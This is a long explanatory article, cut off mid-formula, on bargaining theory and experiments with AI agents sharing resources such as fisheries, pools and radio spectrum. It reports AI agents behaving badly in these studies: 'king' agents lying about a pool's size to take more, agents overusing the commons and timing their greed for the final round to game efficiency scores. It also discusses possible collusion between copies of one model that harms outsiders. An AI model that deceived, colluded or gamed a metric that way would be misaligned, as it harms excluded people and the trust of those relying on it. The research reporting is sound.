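# Negotiation between AI agents over shared resources, rights and public outcomes

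## How bargaining works and how outsiders can lose

Negotiation between AI agents is bargaining in which software makes the offers and accepts or refuses them. An AI agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal someone has given it, for example by making offers or placing orders. Many run on language models, which are AI models trained on text that can converse, reason and use tools. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on the economics of such agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues count both the shopper who sends out an assistant and the platform whose agents deal with that shopper as principals.

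Walmart already uses AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, as Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). Each side in these talks has a person or an agent representing its interests. The result may also affect outsiders, who have a stake in it but no agent to represent them. Economists use the word externality for a cost or benefit that a deal or action places on someone who did not agree to it. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) traces the word to the late 1950s, though the idea is older.

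The theory of bargaining predates AI agents by decades, and most of it fits in one small example.

### Dividing a surplus

Two water companies draw on the same river. The river is a common-pool resource, meaning that many users can draw on it and whatever one takes is unavailable to the others. Each company has an AI agent to negotiate for it. Without a deal, the first company earns $20 million a year and the second earns $10 million. If they pool their pumps and reservoirs and take more water, they earn $90 million a year together.

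The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal, here 20 for the first company and 10 for the second. The surplus is how much more the parties get in total with a deal than without one, here 90 minus 30, or 60. A party's reservation value is the least it would accept. The first company should refuse anything below 20 and the second anything below 10, so the first company's share can range from 20 to 80. Both companies prefer any division inside that range to no deal, but each wants a larger share for itself.

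In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed a way to pick one. He imagined two highly rational bargainers with equal skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and set conditions for their agreement. They should not settle on a deal if another available deal is better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The choice also should not depend on the units in which each bargainer measures satisfaction. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

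Let x be the first water company's income under the deal. Its gain is x − 20. The second company receives 90 − x, so its gain is 80 − x. The product (x − 20)(80 − x) is largest at x = 50, which leaves the second company with 40. Each side then gains 30, and the product is 900. A division of 60 and 30 would give gains of 40 and 20 and a product of 800.

The gains are equal here because money can change hands. Nash also worked through a case without money, in which two people, Bill and Jack, barter small belongings. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. This swap is worth 12 to Bill and 5 to Jack, each on his own scale. If the two can also pay each other in cash, and value it about equally at every amount, the rule gives both the same money profit.

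A stronger fallback gets a party a larger share even if the party never uses it. Suppose the first company builds a reservoir that would raise its no-deal income from 20 to 40, while the joint total stays at 90. The surplus shrinks to 40, and each side gains 20 over its no-deal income. The first company now gets 60 and the second gets 30, a shift of 10 to the first company.

Real bargainers seldom meet Nash's conditions. They hide what a deal is worth to them, and they sometimes fight even when a deal would leave both better off. His rule is best used as a reference point for what two equally skilled and fully informed parties would agree on.

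### Patience

Nash did not model the negotiation itself. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled it as a game of alternating offers, which *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) describes as dividing a cake. One person proposes a division, and the game ends if the other accepts it. If the other rejects it, they swap roles and the second person makes a proposal.

The result depends on how much value each party loses by waiting. Each party has a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, which is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. A gain of 60 next round is worth 54 now to a party with δ = 0.9 and 24 to a party with δ = 0.4.

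The solution takes a few lines. Let x be the share of the surplus that the first company keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that the second company keeps when the offer is its own. If the second company rejects an offer, it can get y one round later, which is worth δ₂y to it now. The first company therefore offers exactly δ₂y and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δ₂y. The same reasoning with the roles reversed gives y = 1 − δ₁x. Putting the two together,

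x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

The more patient party gets more. Applied to the surplus of 60, with the first company making the opening offer and both companies earning their usual 20 and 10 while they talk, the formula gives these incomes:

| Discount factor, first company | Discount factor, second company | First company ends with | Second company ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.6 | 38.4 |
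| 0.9 | 0.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 29.4 | 60.6 |

In the first row, making the opening offer gives the first company slightly more than its share of the Nash split of 50 and 40. This advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter, because a short wait reduces the payoffs only slightly. With both discount factors at 0.99, the first company ends with 50.15, and as the wait between rounds approaches zero, the two theories give the same split.

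Liang and Xu tested the prediction in 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer who privately knew the demand for a product bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. Each agent's prompt included both sides' discount factors. Those factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain.

In the experiment, though, patience was only a number in a prompt. A person who needs a quick deal has to hide it, whereas a company can instruct its agent to bargain as if delay cost nothing. Liang and Xu therefore separate an agent's "strategic patience", which the principal sets, from the principal's "economic patience", the real cost of delay. The other company can give its agent the same instruction, which returns the split to roughly even. This may also lengthen the talks, since pairs in which both agents had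 a factor of 0.9 needed 3.39 rounds on average, against 2.63 when the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9.

The split also depended on which vendor made the model, an effect for which theory has no formula. When each model bargained with a copy of itself under the same prompts, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

### A village downstream

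A village also lives off the same river, but nobody represents it in the talks. If the companies make their deal and take more water, the village loses 80 in crops, fishing and the cost of new wells.

| | No deal | Deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Second company | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Village | 0 | −80 | −80 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | −20 |

Each agent compares its principal's income with and without an agreement and finds a gain of 30. Neither agent counts the village's loss, so the deal goes ahead even though it reduces total welfare, the sum over everyone affected, by 20.

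Neither agent has made a mistake or disobeyed its principal, and a more capable pair would reach the same result. Nash's model includes only two people and the bargains open to them, so when economists call his solution efficient, they mean that no other bargain is better for both. If the village were a third party with a veto, the surplus to be shared would be −20. No set of payments could leave all three better off than before, so rational parties would not make a deal.

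### What Coase showed

One response to the village's problem is a tax or a ban. Economists long associated that approach with Arthur Pigou, whose work on social costs dates from 1920. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) asked instead what would happen if the person harmed could bargain too.

Coase began by rejecting the usual description of the problem, in which A harms B and the law must restrain A, because restraining A harms A too. The companies' pumping costs the village 80, and banning it would cost the companies 60. Coase thought the question was which harm to avoid, and on these figures it is the village's, because it is larger.

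Coase's own illustration was a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without the steer, and the rancher loses that payment if he keeps it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he keeps the same herd. Coase concluded that, if bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the arrangement with the highest total value whatever the law says about liability.

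The same argument applies to the village. Suppose first that it has no right to the water, so the companies may pump as they please. The deal is worth 60 to them, so the village must offer at least 60 to stop it. The village would pay up to 80, and splitting the difference of 20 evenly puts the payment at 70. The companies leave the water in the river, and the total stays at 30.

Suppose instead that the village holds the right and the companies need its consent. The village would sell for no less than 80. The companies gain only 60 from the deal, so they would not pay that much, and the water again stays in the river.

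So the river fares the same under both rules, but the village is worse off without the right. With the right, it keeps what it had and pays nothing. Without it, the village pays about 70 to keep the same thing, and the companies collect 100 between them, more than the deal itself would have earned. Coase's result covers where the water goes but leaves open who pays whom. He wrote that, within the range both sides would accept, the payment depends on "the shrewdness of the farmer and the cattle-raiser as bargainers". If the companies have the better agent, the village pays closer to 80.

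Payments of this kind also encourage threats. Coase conceded that a rancher might enlarge his herd to get the farmer to pay him more to shrink it again, but treated such moves as preliminaries that do not change the final arrangement. They can still change how much is paid, so a company that expects to be paid for not pumping has a reason to announce plans to pump.

The result also holds only if bargaining is free, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". The village has to find out about the deal, gather its households, agree on an offer, negotiate with two companies and check that they keep their word. The costs of these steps are called transaction costs. Because the companies will not accept less than 60, the village can gain at most 20 by paying them instead of suffering the loss. It will therefore bargain if its transaction costs are below 20. If they are 25, it will not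 bargain, the deal will go ahead and total welfare will fall by 20.

When there are transaction costs, the outcome depends much more on who holds the legal right. If the village holds it and can enforce a refusal, it only has to refuse the deal, and the result is efficient even where organising a counter-offer would be far too expensive. But giving outsiders the right is not always best. If the harm to the village were 40 rather than 80, the deal would raise total welfare by 20, and the companies could pay between 40 and 60 for the village's consent. If reaching every household cost more than 20, however, they would give up and the gain would be lost. Coase concluded more generally that some arrangements of rights produce more value than others, and that high bargaining costs can lock in a poor one.

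George Stigler, Coase's colleague at Chicago, named the result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. According to Medema, economists have since stated it in dozens of inconsistent ways. Medema separates two claims. The efficiency claim is that rational parties who bargain at no cost will allocate resources efficiently, however the law first distributes the rights. The invariance claim is that they will reach the same allocation whatever that first distribution is. This second claim also requires that the parties' wealth not alter how they value things or limit what they can offer.

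That condition matters for a poor village. Suppose the village would lose 80 but has savings of only 50 and cannot borrow. Without the right to the water, it cannot offer the 60 that the companies require, so the deal goes ahead even if negotiating costs nothing. Economists would still call the result efficient, because no payment the village can make would leave both sides better off. If the village held the right, it would turn down an offer of 60 and keep its water.

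Coase did not consider the theorem his main point. Medema counts 14 pages on costless bargaining in the 44-page article. Most of the rest concerns a world in which markets, firms and governments all cost something to run, and the best available choice may be any of them, or doing nothing. Coase discussed direct regulation as an alternative to private bargains when smoke affects a vast number of people.

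### When better bargaining does harm

Costly, unreliable bargaining has partly protected the village by preventing some deals that would harm it. If human negotiators for the two companies fail to agree half the time, the village's expected loss is 40. With AI agents that always agree, that loss rises to 80, the companies' expected gain rises from 30 to 60, and the expected fall in total welfare rises from 10 to 20.

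People often fail to reach deals that would benefit both sides. Freyberger and Larsen (2025, *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*) estimated that for the median product on eBay, 37% of negotiations break down even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Larsen (2014, *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*) found that 17 to 24% of pairs bargaining over used cars at wholesale auctions missed a deal that would have benefited both. The village's expected loss would be about 50 at the eBay rate and between 61 and 66 at the car-auction rates.

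AI agents fail to agree much less often in experiments. Liang and Xu's agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, and the flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, agreed every time. At a 98.9% agreement rate, the village's expected loss is 79. In *TERMS Bench*, a test of 13 language-model agents in price negotiations, the frontier models also nearly always closed the deal, but they differed in how much of the surplus they won. The share won matters a great deal to an agent's principal but does not affect the village.

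The contrast with people is probably smaller than these figures suggest. In Liang and Xu's experiment, a profitable deal always existed, both sides knew the price and the production cost, and an agent that failed to agree got nothing, whereas an eBay buyer can look at another listing. Liang and Xu's review of earlier work also notes that people in laboratory bargaining with hidden information reach agreement at high rates. The review includes one direct comparison, by Kirshner and colleagues in 2026, which found language-model agents more inclined to agree than humans. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that agents are more inclined to agree than people, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

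An agent that agrees readily can also hurt its principal. With the weakest models Liang and Xu tested, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one party, despite instructions to refuse such terms, whereas the flagship models signed no such contracts.

Agreement can also help outsiders. Had the companies' plan included a dam that spared the village 80 in flood damage, every failed negotiation would have cost the village 80, and it would have fared best with agents that always agree. Whether an agreement is good overall depends on the sign and size of the externality. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for AI systems that cooperate well, lists harm to those "excluded from the cooperating set" among the possible downsides of success. Its examples include the reputation systems of illegal online markets, which help criminals trust one another. It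 also warns of collusion, in which parties who should compete coordinate at the expense of others. It leaves open the question of when a gain in cooperative skill does more good than harm.

### What AI agents change

The deal in the water example could happen without AI. Companies have long made deals that harm people downstream. AI agents change how quickly, how often and how cheaply such deals can happen, and how similar the negotiators are to each other.

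Liang and Xu observe that a round of offers between two language models takes seconds, so an entire negotiation can end before outsiders hear that it has begun. A village that used to learn of a plan during months of talks would instead learn of it from the contract. Human review and approval may slow the process, but those steps exist to protect the principal, not outsiders. AI agents can also hold far more negotiations than people can. A single recent competition ran more than 180,000 between AI agents.

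The fall in transaction costs may matter most. These are the costs of searching for partners, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do this work at very low marginal cost and to take on projects that nobody would have attempted before. Some harmful deals have been avoided so far only because they were too much trouble to arrange. The water companies would not make a deal worth 60 if lawyers' and engineers' time cost them 65, but they would if it cost 1, and the village would then have a new problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest.

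Cheap bargaining could also help the village. If an agent cuts the village's organising costs from 25 to 5, a counter-offer becomes worthwhile and the deal stops. The village still has to pay at least 60 unless the law gives it the right to the water, and it needs the agent before the companies sign. Shahidi and colleagues themselves warn that markets full of agents may produce poor outcomes even when each user was right to adopt one, particularly where there are externalities.

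The last difference is that AI agents can be copies of the same model. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can train a model once and then run it in millions of instances. Both water companies may well use the same one. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that systems built on one base model may find it easier to reason about each other. That could help two agents find a good deal quickly, but it could also help the agents of rival sellers avoid competing. Copies also share faults, so a widely used model that forgets to ask about the village repeats that mistake in every negotiation it handles, whereas a human negotiator makes it in one set of talks.

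## A simulated fishery shared by AI agents

The river in the water example is a common-pool resource, as are fish stocks, pastures, radio spectrum and the job queue of a shared server. These resources are easy to overuse because it is usually hard to keep users out.

The best-known account of how people ruin such resources is *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a 1968 article by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. He pictured herders on a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the income from it, while the damage from overgrazing falls on everyone. Each herder therefore gains by adding animals even when the pasture is overstocked, and they keep adding them until the grass fails. Hardin thought the remedy was private ownership or rules backed by coercion.

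The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with cases of villages and fishing communities that had looked after shared resources for generations under their own rules. She listed design principles that the lasting arrangements had in common, and experiments with AI agents bear on four of them: it is clear who may use the resource, the people bound by a rule can take part in changing it, someone watches the resource and its users, and penalties for breaking the rules start small and grow with repeated violations.

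### The rules of the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim to test whether groups of language models can keep a shared resource going. Five agents fish one lake for up to twelve months. All five run on the same model and get the same instructions, which the researchers worded to encourage neither greed nor restraint. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and every month has the same steps:

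1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and all the catches happen at once.
2. Every agent learns what the others took.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses and nobody can catch any more fish. Two other versions use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture and each sheep eats a hectare of grass a month. In the other, factory owners share a river, each pallet of goods pollutes 1% of the water, and the clean part doubles at the end of the month.

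The group can take half of the fish in the lake each month without shrinking the stock. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100. The agents can repeat this indefinitely, and each catches 120 tons over a year. If each takes 12 tons, the first month leaves 40, which grow to 80, and the second leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents take the last 40 tons, 8 each, and the lake is empty. Each has then caught 32 tons, 88 fewer than it would have caught over the year by taking 10 a month.

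If all five agents take as much as they can, the lake is empty after one month and each has about 20 tons. In bargaining terms, 20 tons is the disagreement point, an equal deal is worth 120 tons to each agent, and the surplus is 100 tons each. But nobody can enforce the deal, so an agent can promise in the discussion to take 10 tons and then take 20.

Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each. That leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. To refill the lake, the five have to cut the next month's total catch from 50 tons to 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons and each of the others catches 16, when all five could have caught 20. As in Hardin's pasture, the agent that takes too much gains, here by 6 tons, while the group as a whole loses 10.

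A computer can easily find the best plan. In *Kant-Q* (2026), a learning algorithm that uses no language and picks one action for all five agents caught 120 tons per agent in this fishery. When the agents learned separately and each was rewarded for the group's total catch, the lake's fish also lasted the year. The agents averaged 113 tons each but split the catch unequally.

### The first results

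Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. Only five of the 13 models in their main comparison ever kept a resource alive for the full year.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
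| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Most of the other eight emptied the resource in the first month. Groups did better with the fishery than with the pasture or the river, possibly because a fisher has to track only fish, while a shepherd has to track both sheep and grass.

All of these models are long out of date, so their survival rates are mainly of historical interest, but the follow-up tests remain more relevant. When the researchers removed the discussion for the four models that survived most often, overuse rose by 22%. More than half of what the agents said to each other was negotiation, and in most conversations they settled on limits at or below the sustainable level. An agent that had taken more than the others usually avoided the subject instead of arguing for a larger share.

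Another test used universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which one asks what would happen if everybody did the same. The researchers told each agent, in a line added to its memory, that if everyone took more than the sustainable limit, the stock would shrink next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average, and each agent's catch rose by 29 units. The added line also included the limit, already calculated for that month. Models choosing alone had picked a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time, so some of the gain may have come from being given the limit rather than from moral reasoning.

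In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and did not know what the others had agreed. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch nearly halved, to 34.8. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. The group could only try to persuade the newcomer, because it had no way to exclude or fine it.

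### When one agent can take what is left

GovSim's agents all have the same powers, but real users of a commons often do not. For example, a farmer at the head of an irrigation canal draws water before anyone further down. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted a laboratory experiment that Ostrom, James Cox and James Walker had run on people. Four agents who cannot talk to each other share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever they leave in the pool doubles each round, up to $120.

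Unlike in GovSim, agents also earn money from what is left in the pool. Each agent earns a third of what it takes and a quarter of what the group leaves. If an agent takes another $3, it earns $1 more from taking and 75 cents less from the pool, so it gains 25 cents for the round, while each of the other three agents loses 75 cents.

Borah compared groups of equals with groups in which one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. That agent is either a "boss", who may take up to $30 like everyone else, or a "king", who may take everything that remains. In a final version, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie about it. Across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, by 72.7% with a king and by 87.3% with a king who could lie. Kings in the six models that Borah examined most closely misstated the pool's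 size in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which encouraged the others to take less and left more for the king.

GPT-5's groups lasted all twelve rounds in every run when the agents were equals or had a boss, but they never did with a king, and the pool was gone after about four rounds. GPT-4o's groups survived every run with an honest king and 60% of runs with one who could lie. The titles themselves do not seem to matter. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini and got nearly the same results.

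In the original experiment, 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of Borah's version, GPT-4o took $17.40, GPT-5 took $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. The human game had only one round, so the kings had no future income to protect. The larger figures look worse because the models had eleven more rounds of income to protect.

These results also complicate Piatti and colleagues' explanation that the early failures happened because models could not think through the long-term effects of greed. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 of Borah's test questions, yet its groups with a king collapsed in the first or second round. An agent that moves last and can take whatever is left may have little reason to stay within the sustainable limit, even if it knows what that limit is.

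### Rules that the agents write themselves

Ostrom's communities made and enforced rules, but GovSim's agents could only talk about them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets the agents pass and enforce laws. After each harvest, any of the five agents can propose a law written as a short computer program. The law can cap catches, fine offenders, move fish between agents' accounts and a common treasury, or expel a member. Software tests the law on a copy of the lake and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

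Each agent now also needs 7 tons a round to survive, or 35 for the group. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and if those run out it leaves the game for good. Rehm varied how much the lake could hold:

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Survived without starvation, no laws | Survived without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 tons | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 tons | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
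| Shrinks to 56 tons | 28 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Each percentage covers 40 runs, five on each of eight models. The gain of 22.5 points under abundance is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.035 when taken alone, but rises to 0.211 after correction for the six such comparisons Rehm ran.

On the smallest lake, the agents' laws made almost no difference, although expelling one member early would have kept the others alive, since a catch of 28 tons feeds exactly four agents. The agents saw this, and proposals to expel named members made up 16.9% of all proposals across the three lakes, but only 1.6% of those passed. On the smallest lake, many of these proposals would have expelled two or more members at once, often including the agent who made the proposal.

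Support for an expulsion depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and put versions of it to the models again. When the preview named the agent that would be expelled immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the same expulsion would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effect, 54.7% were. Two-thirds of the voters' written reasons in the delayed case mentioned the expulsion, so they had not overlooked it. In a follow-up test, an immediate expulsion of one unnamed agent won 15% of votes, so the delay seems to have mattered more than the missing name.

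A gentler remedy, starting the treasury with 100 tons, worked as well as any. It raised survival on the smallest lake to 27.5%, and ten of the 40 groups kept all five members. Letting the models reason at length before acting also raised survival to 27.5%, but every group that survived this way expelled someone. When one agent could pass laws alone, survival reached only 15%.

Other studies have tested lighter forms of government. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that voted for a leader's policy did best on welfare and survival, and they most often chose leaders who aimed at the group's total reward. The fishery in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) is closer to Ostrom's monitoring and penalties. Its agents can report each other and see who has been banned, and its norms are adapted from the United Nations' code of conduct for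 responsible fisheries.

### Hundreds of agents

Hundreds of assistants acting for strangers may be unable to talk to one another as five agents can. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 4 to 256 agents with no communication. They asked three models to write strategies for a user who cared about either the group's interests or their own, and then to turn each strategy into code. In each round of the common-pool game, every agent either limits its use or takes twice as much, knowing only the stock and how many others held back.

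Group size matters because one agent's overfishing depletes the stock less in a larger group. If the stock is full and every agent shows restraint, it recovers completely. If one agent in a group of four takes twice as much as the others, the next round starts with 84% of the full stock, a loss that affects that agent too. In a group of 64, the same choice leaves 99%, so the agent still doubles its take but is hardly affected by the loss.

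Willis and colleagues then let 512 simulated users copy whichever users earned more. With groups of four, just over half the users ended up with strategies meant to serve the group, and total welfare settled at 91% of the possible range. With groups of 64, only 19% did, and welfare settled at 15%. Groups of 64 rarely consist entirely of cooperators, but small groups sometimes do, and their members then earn enough for others to copy them. Real users also stay with a product out of habit or because switching is inconvenient, so the simulation is better evidence of which strategies users would move toward than of how fast they would move.

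### Newer models

Results with newer models are mixed. In Rehm's experiment on the full-sized lake, without any laws, all five GPT-5.4 Mini agents survived every run. Each caught 84 tons over the year, exactly the 7 tons a round it needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents destroyed the fishery after 2.6 rounds on average, but with laws they avoided both collapse and starvation in four out of five runs. Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished, but some caught too little to live on, and on average only 1.6 of the five survived to the end.

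Discussion still seems to matter. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion on Qwen3.5-35B, a model from February 2026. With an ordinary prompt, the fishery lasted 46.5% of the twelve months on average, the pasture 21.3% and the river 11.7%. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do helped somewhat in the fishery but hardly at all in the other two, possibly because an agent that expects others to take from the shared resource has a reason to take from it first.

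The resources lasted far longer under a different prompt, with instructions for each agent to work out from the shared situation whether the group had to divide something, and then to take the part that its label indicated. The three resources then lasted 99.0%, 72.0% and 84.5% of the year. Since all five agents were copies of one model, they tended to arrive at the same division without communicating. Hammond and colleagues had suggested that copies might coordinate more easily, and these copies did, but only when prompted to consider a division.

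The agents are sensitive to wording in general. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded one another. Groups told they were friendly usually sustained the resource better than groups told they were hostile. But compared with saying nothing about relations, friendliness helped some models and hurt others. On Rehm's smallest lake, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time with one added sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time with one about self-interest.

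None of these studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, partly because of cost. Willis and colleagues kept their models at low reasoning effort to save money, and Rehm recommends that future work find a cheaper simulator than GovSim.

### Who else depends on the lake

People other than the five agents also have an interest in the fish, including those who will want to fish the lake after the twelfth month, those who live along the water and those who eat the catch. GovSim measures how long the stock lasts, how much the agents catch, how close they come to the sustainable maximum, how equally they share and how often they overfish. Borah, Rehm, and Willis and colleagues added other measures, but these too cover only the group's members and the stock, so none of the four experiments measures losses to outsiders.

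A group that keeps the lake full for its own future use also happens to give later users some protection, but only until the group no longer needs the lake. Five GovSim agents who knew that the year was ending could take 20 tons each in the last month and finish with 130 tons each instead of 120. The lake would be empty, but the efficiency score would still be 100%. In Willis and colleagues' game, the best possible score requires holding back for 19 rounds and stripping the resource in the twentieth. In runs that Borah reproduces, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round, when they took a large share. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) comes closest to accounting for later users. It compares agents' use of a shared energy reserve with benchmark paths that give later service more or less weight.

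Outsiders fare worst in the river version, where the factories' pollution harms people downstream. A perfectly managed group of factories makes 50 pallets a month, which pollutes half the river, and the water recovers in time for the next month. GovSim scores this as full efficiency. If each pallet earned its maker $1,000 and cost the people downstream $1,500, the best-scoring group would cause a net loss of $25,000 a month. That loss would continue indefinitely if the factories cooperated, but would soon end if they didn't, because they would have to stop producing.

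Catch limits can help or hurt the people who eat the fish. A limit of 50 tons a month protects next year's supply. A limit of 40 tons leaves less fish to buy and protects the supply no better, since the lake refills completely under either limit. If the smaller catch raised the price by more than a quarter, the fishers would earn more from 40 tons than from 50, and their agreement would be a cartel that they could defend as conservation. GovSim has no prices, so its agents have no such motive, and its efficiency score would reflect the smaller catch by falling to 80%.

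In Rehm's experiment, a member can also become an outsider by being expelled, which ends its access to the lake and its vote. The main measure still counts the run as a success as long as nobody starves. The votes on delayed expulsion are also a warning about later users, whose losses are likewise delayed and don't fall on any named individual.

A real fishery is much harder to manage than the simulated one. Nobody knows the stock exactly, growth varies from year to year, boats misreport their catches, and new ones arrive. Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that real commons have more complicated dynamics, and they suggest adding different stakeholders' interests in a later version. The comparisons between conditions probably carry over to real commons better than the survival rates do. It is plausible that discussion helps there too, that unchecked power does harm, and that restraint is harder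 in large anonymous groups. Ostrom and others had already found much of this among people. How often a particular model would wreck a particular resource is harder to predict, because one sentence in the prompt can change the results so much.

AI systems have already overused at least one kind of real commons. Willis and colleagues cite crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and sent so many requests that some sites went down. The sites' users had no say in how much the crawlers took.

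## Radio networks that share spectrum automatically

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters, radars and satellites use to carry signals. It is a common-pool resource because two transmitters on the same frequency at the same time and place can interfere with each other. Unlike a fish stock, it cannot run out. A frequency is free again as soon as a transmission ends, so leaving it unused now does not leave more for later.

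Governments usually prevent radio interference by licensing spectrum. In the US, agencies divide the spectrum into bands and assign each to a company or public body for exclusive use. According to MIT Technology Review's *DARPA is betting on AI to bring the next generation of wireless* (2019), licence holders rarely use their whole band all the time, so a large fraction of the assigned spectrum is idle at any moment. The usual alternative is to open a band to everyone, as with Wi-Fi, but then nobody can count on a clear channel.

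Coase developed his ideas about bargaining in a 1959 article that argued for selling rights to radio frequencies. A sale can move a licence to whoever values it most, but the process is far too slow for lending out a channel during the few seconds when its owner has nothing to send.

### The Spectrum Collaboration Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted radios that could do this kind of lending by themselves. Its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge ran from 2016 to 2019 and offered more than $17 million in prizes, according to *Software Project Management for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency Spectrum Collaboration* (Freeman, Plummer and colleagues, 2019). More than 30 teams entered. Each built a network of ten radios, and in the later matches five rival networks had to share one band without human help.

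The matches took place on a test bed called the Colosseum, which connected real radios through a computer that simulated how signals travel across a city or a burning forest. The networks were AI agents that ran on a mixture of hand-written rules, optimisation and machine learning, without language models.

The networks could exchange messages over a channel separate from the band they were sharing, in a common language that DARPA provided. According to *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (Shea, 2020), they reported the frequencies they were using, the locations of their radios and an estimate of their own score. They could also request blocks of spectrum for particular times. This was a limited form of negotiation in which each network posted its claims and the others adjusted. Networks did not accept or refuse offers, and no promise was binding.

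*Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (Embedded Intelligence Research, 2020), the final report of a team called Zylinium, describes how one network used these messages. The network's software used the reported locations to estimate how strong the signal from each of the 40 rival radios would be at each of its own ten radios. It combined these estimates with the signals its radios could detect, ranked the channels from emptiest to fullest, and kept a short list of the emptiest. Each radio then listened again and picked a channel from that list.

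The messages mattered because a radio cannot always detect by listening that it is disturbing another network. Interference occurs at the receiver, which a hill may hide from the interfering radio. Kurien (2018), in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, notes that when two networks collide, one may be disrupted far more than the other. Zylinium's engineers tested the value of the messages by switching off the part of the software that used them, and found that collaboration raised the group's score more than sensing alone.

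A few teams reported locations that put their radios impossibly far away, so Zylinium's software treated any distance over 5,000 metres as 5,000. The organisers checked some claims about spectrum use and scores. Spectrum use is fairly easy to check, since anyone with an antenna can measure which frequencies a network is using. The agents in Borah's experiment had no such way to check what a king said about the size of the pool.

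### How the score worked

Each network had to deliver a set of data streams, such as voice calls, video and files. Each stream had its own point value and its own requirements for speed and delay. The scorekeeper divided a match into one-second periods. Once a network had met a stream's requirements for a set number of periods in a row, it earned that stream's points in every further period until it missed one, and then it had to start the count again. The network's own score for each second was the total of the points from all its streams.

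The score that counted also depended on the other networks. Let s be a network's own score, m the lowest own score among all the networks in the match, and T a minimum that DARPA set in advance. For that second, the network received

s if m is above T, and m otherwise.

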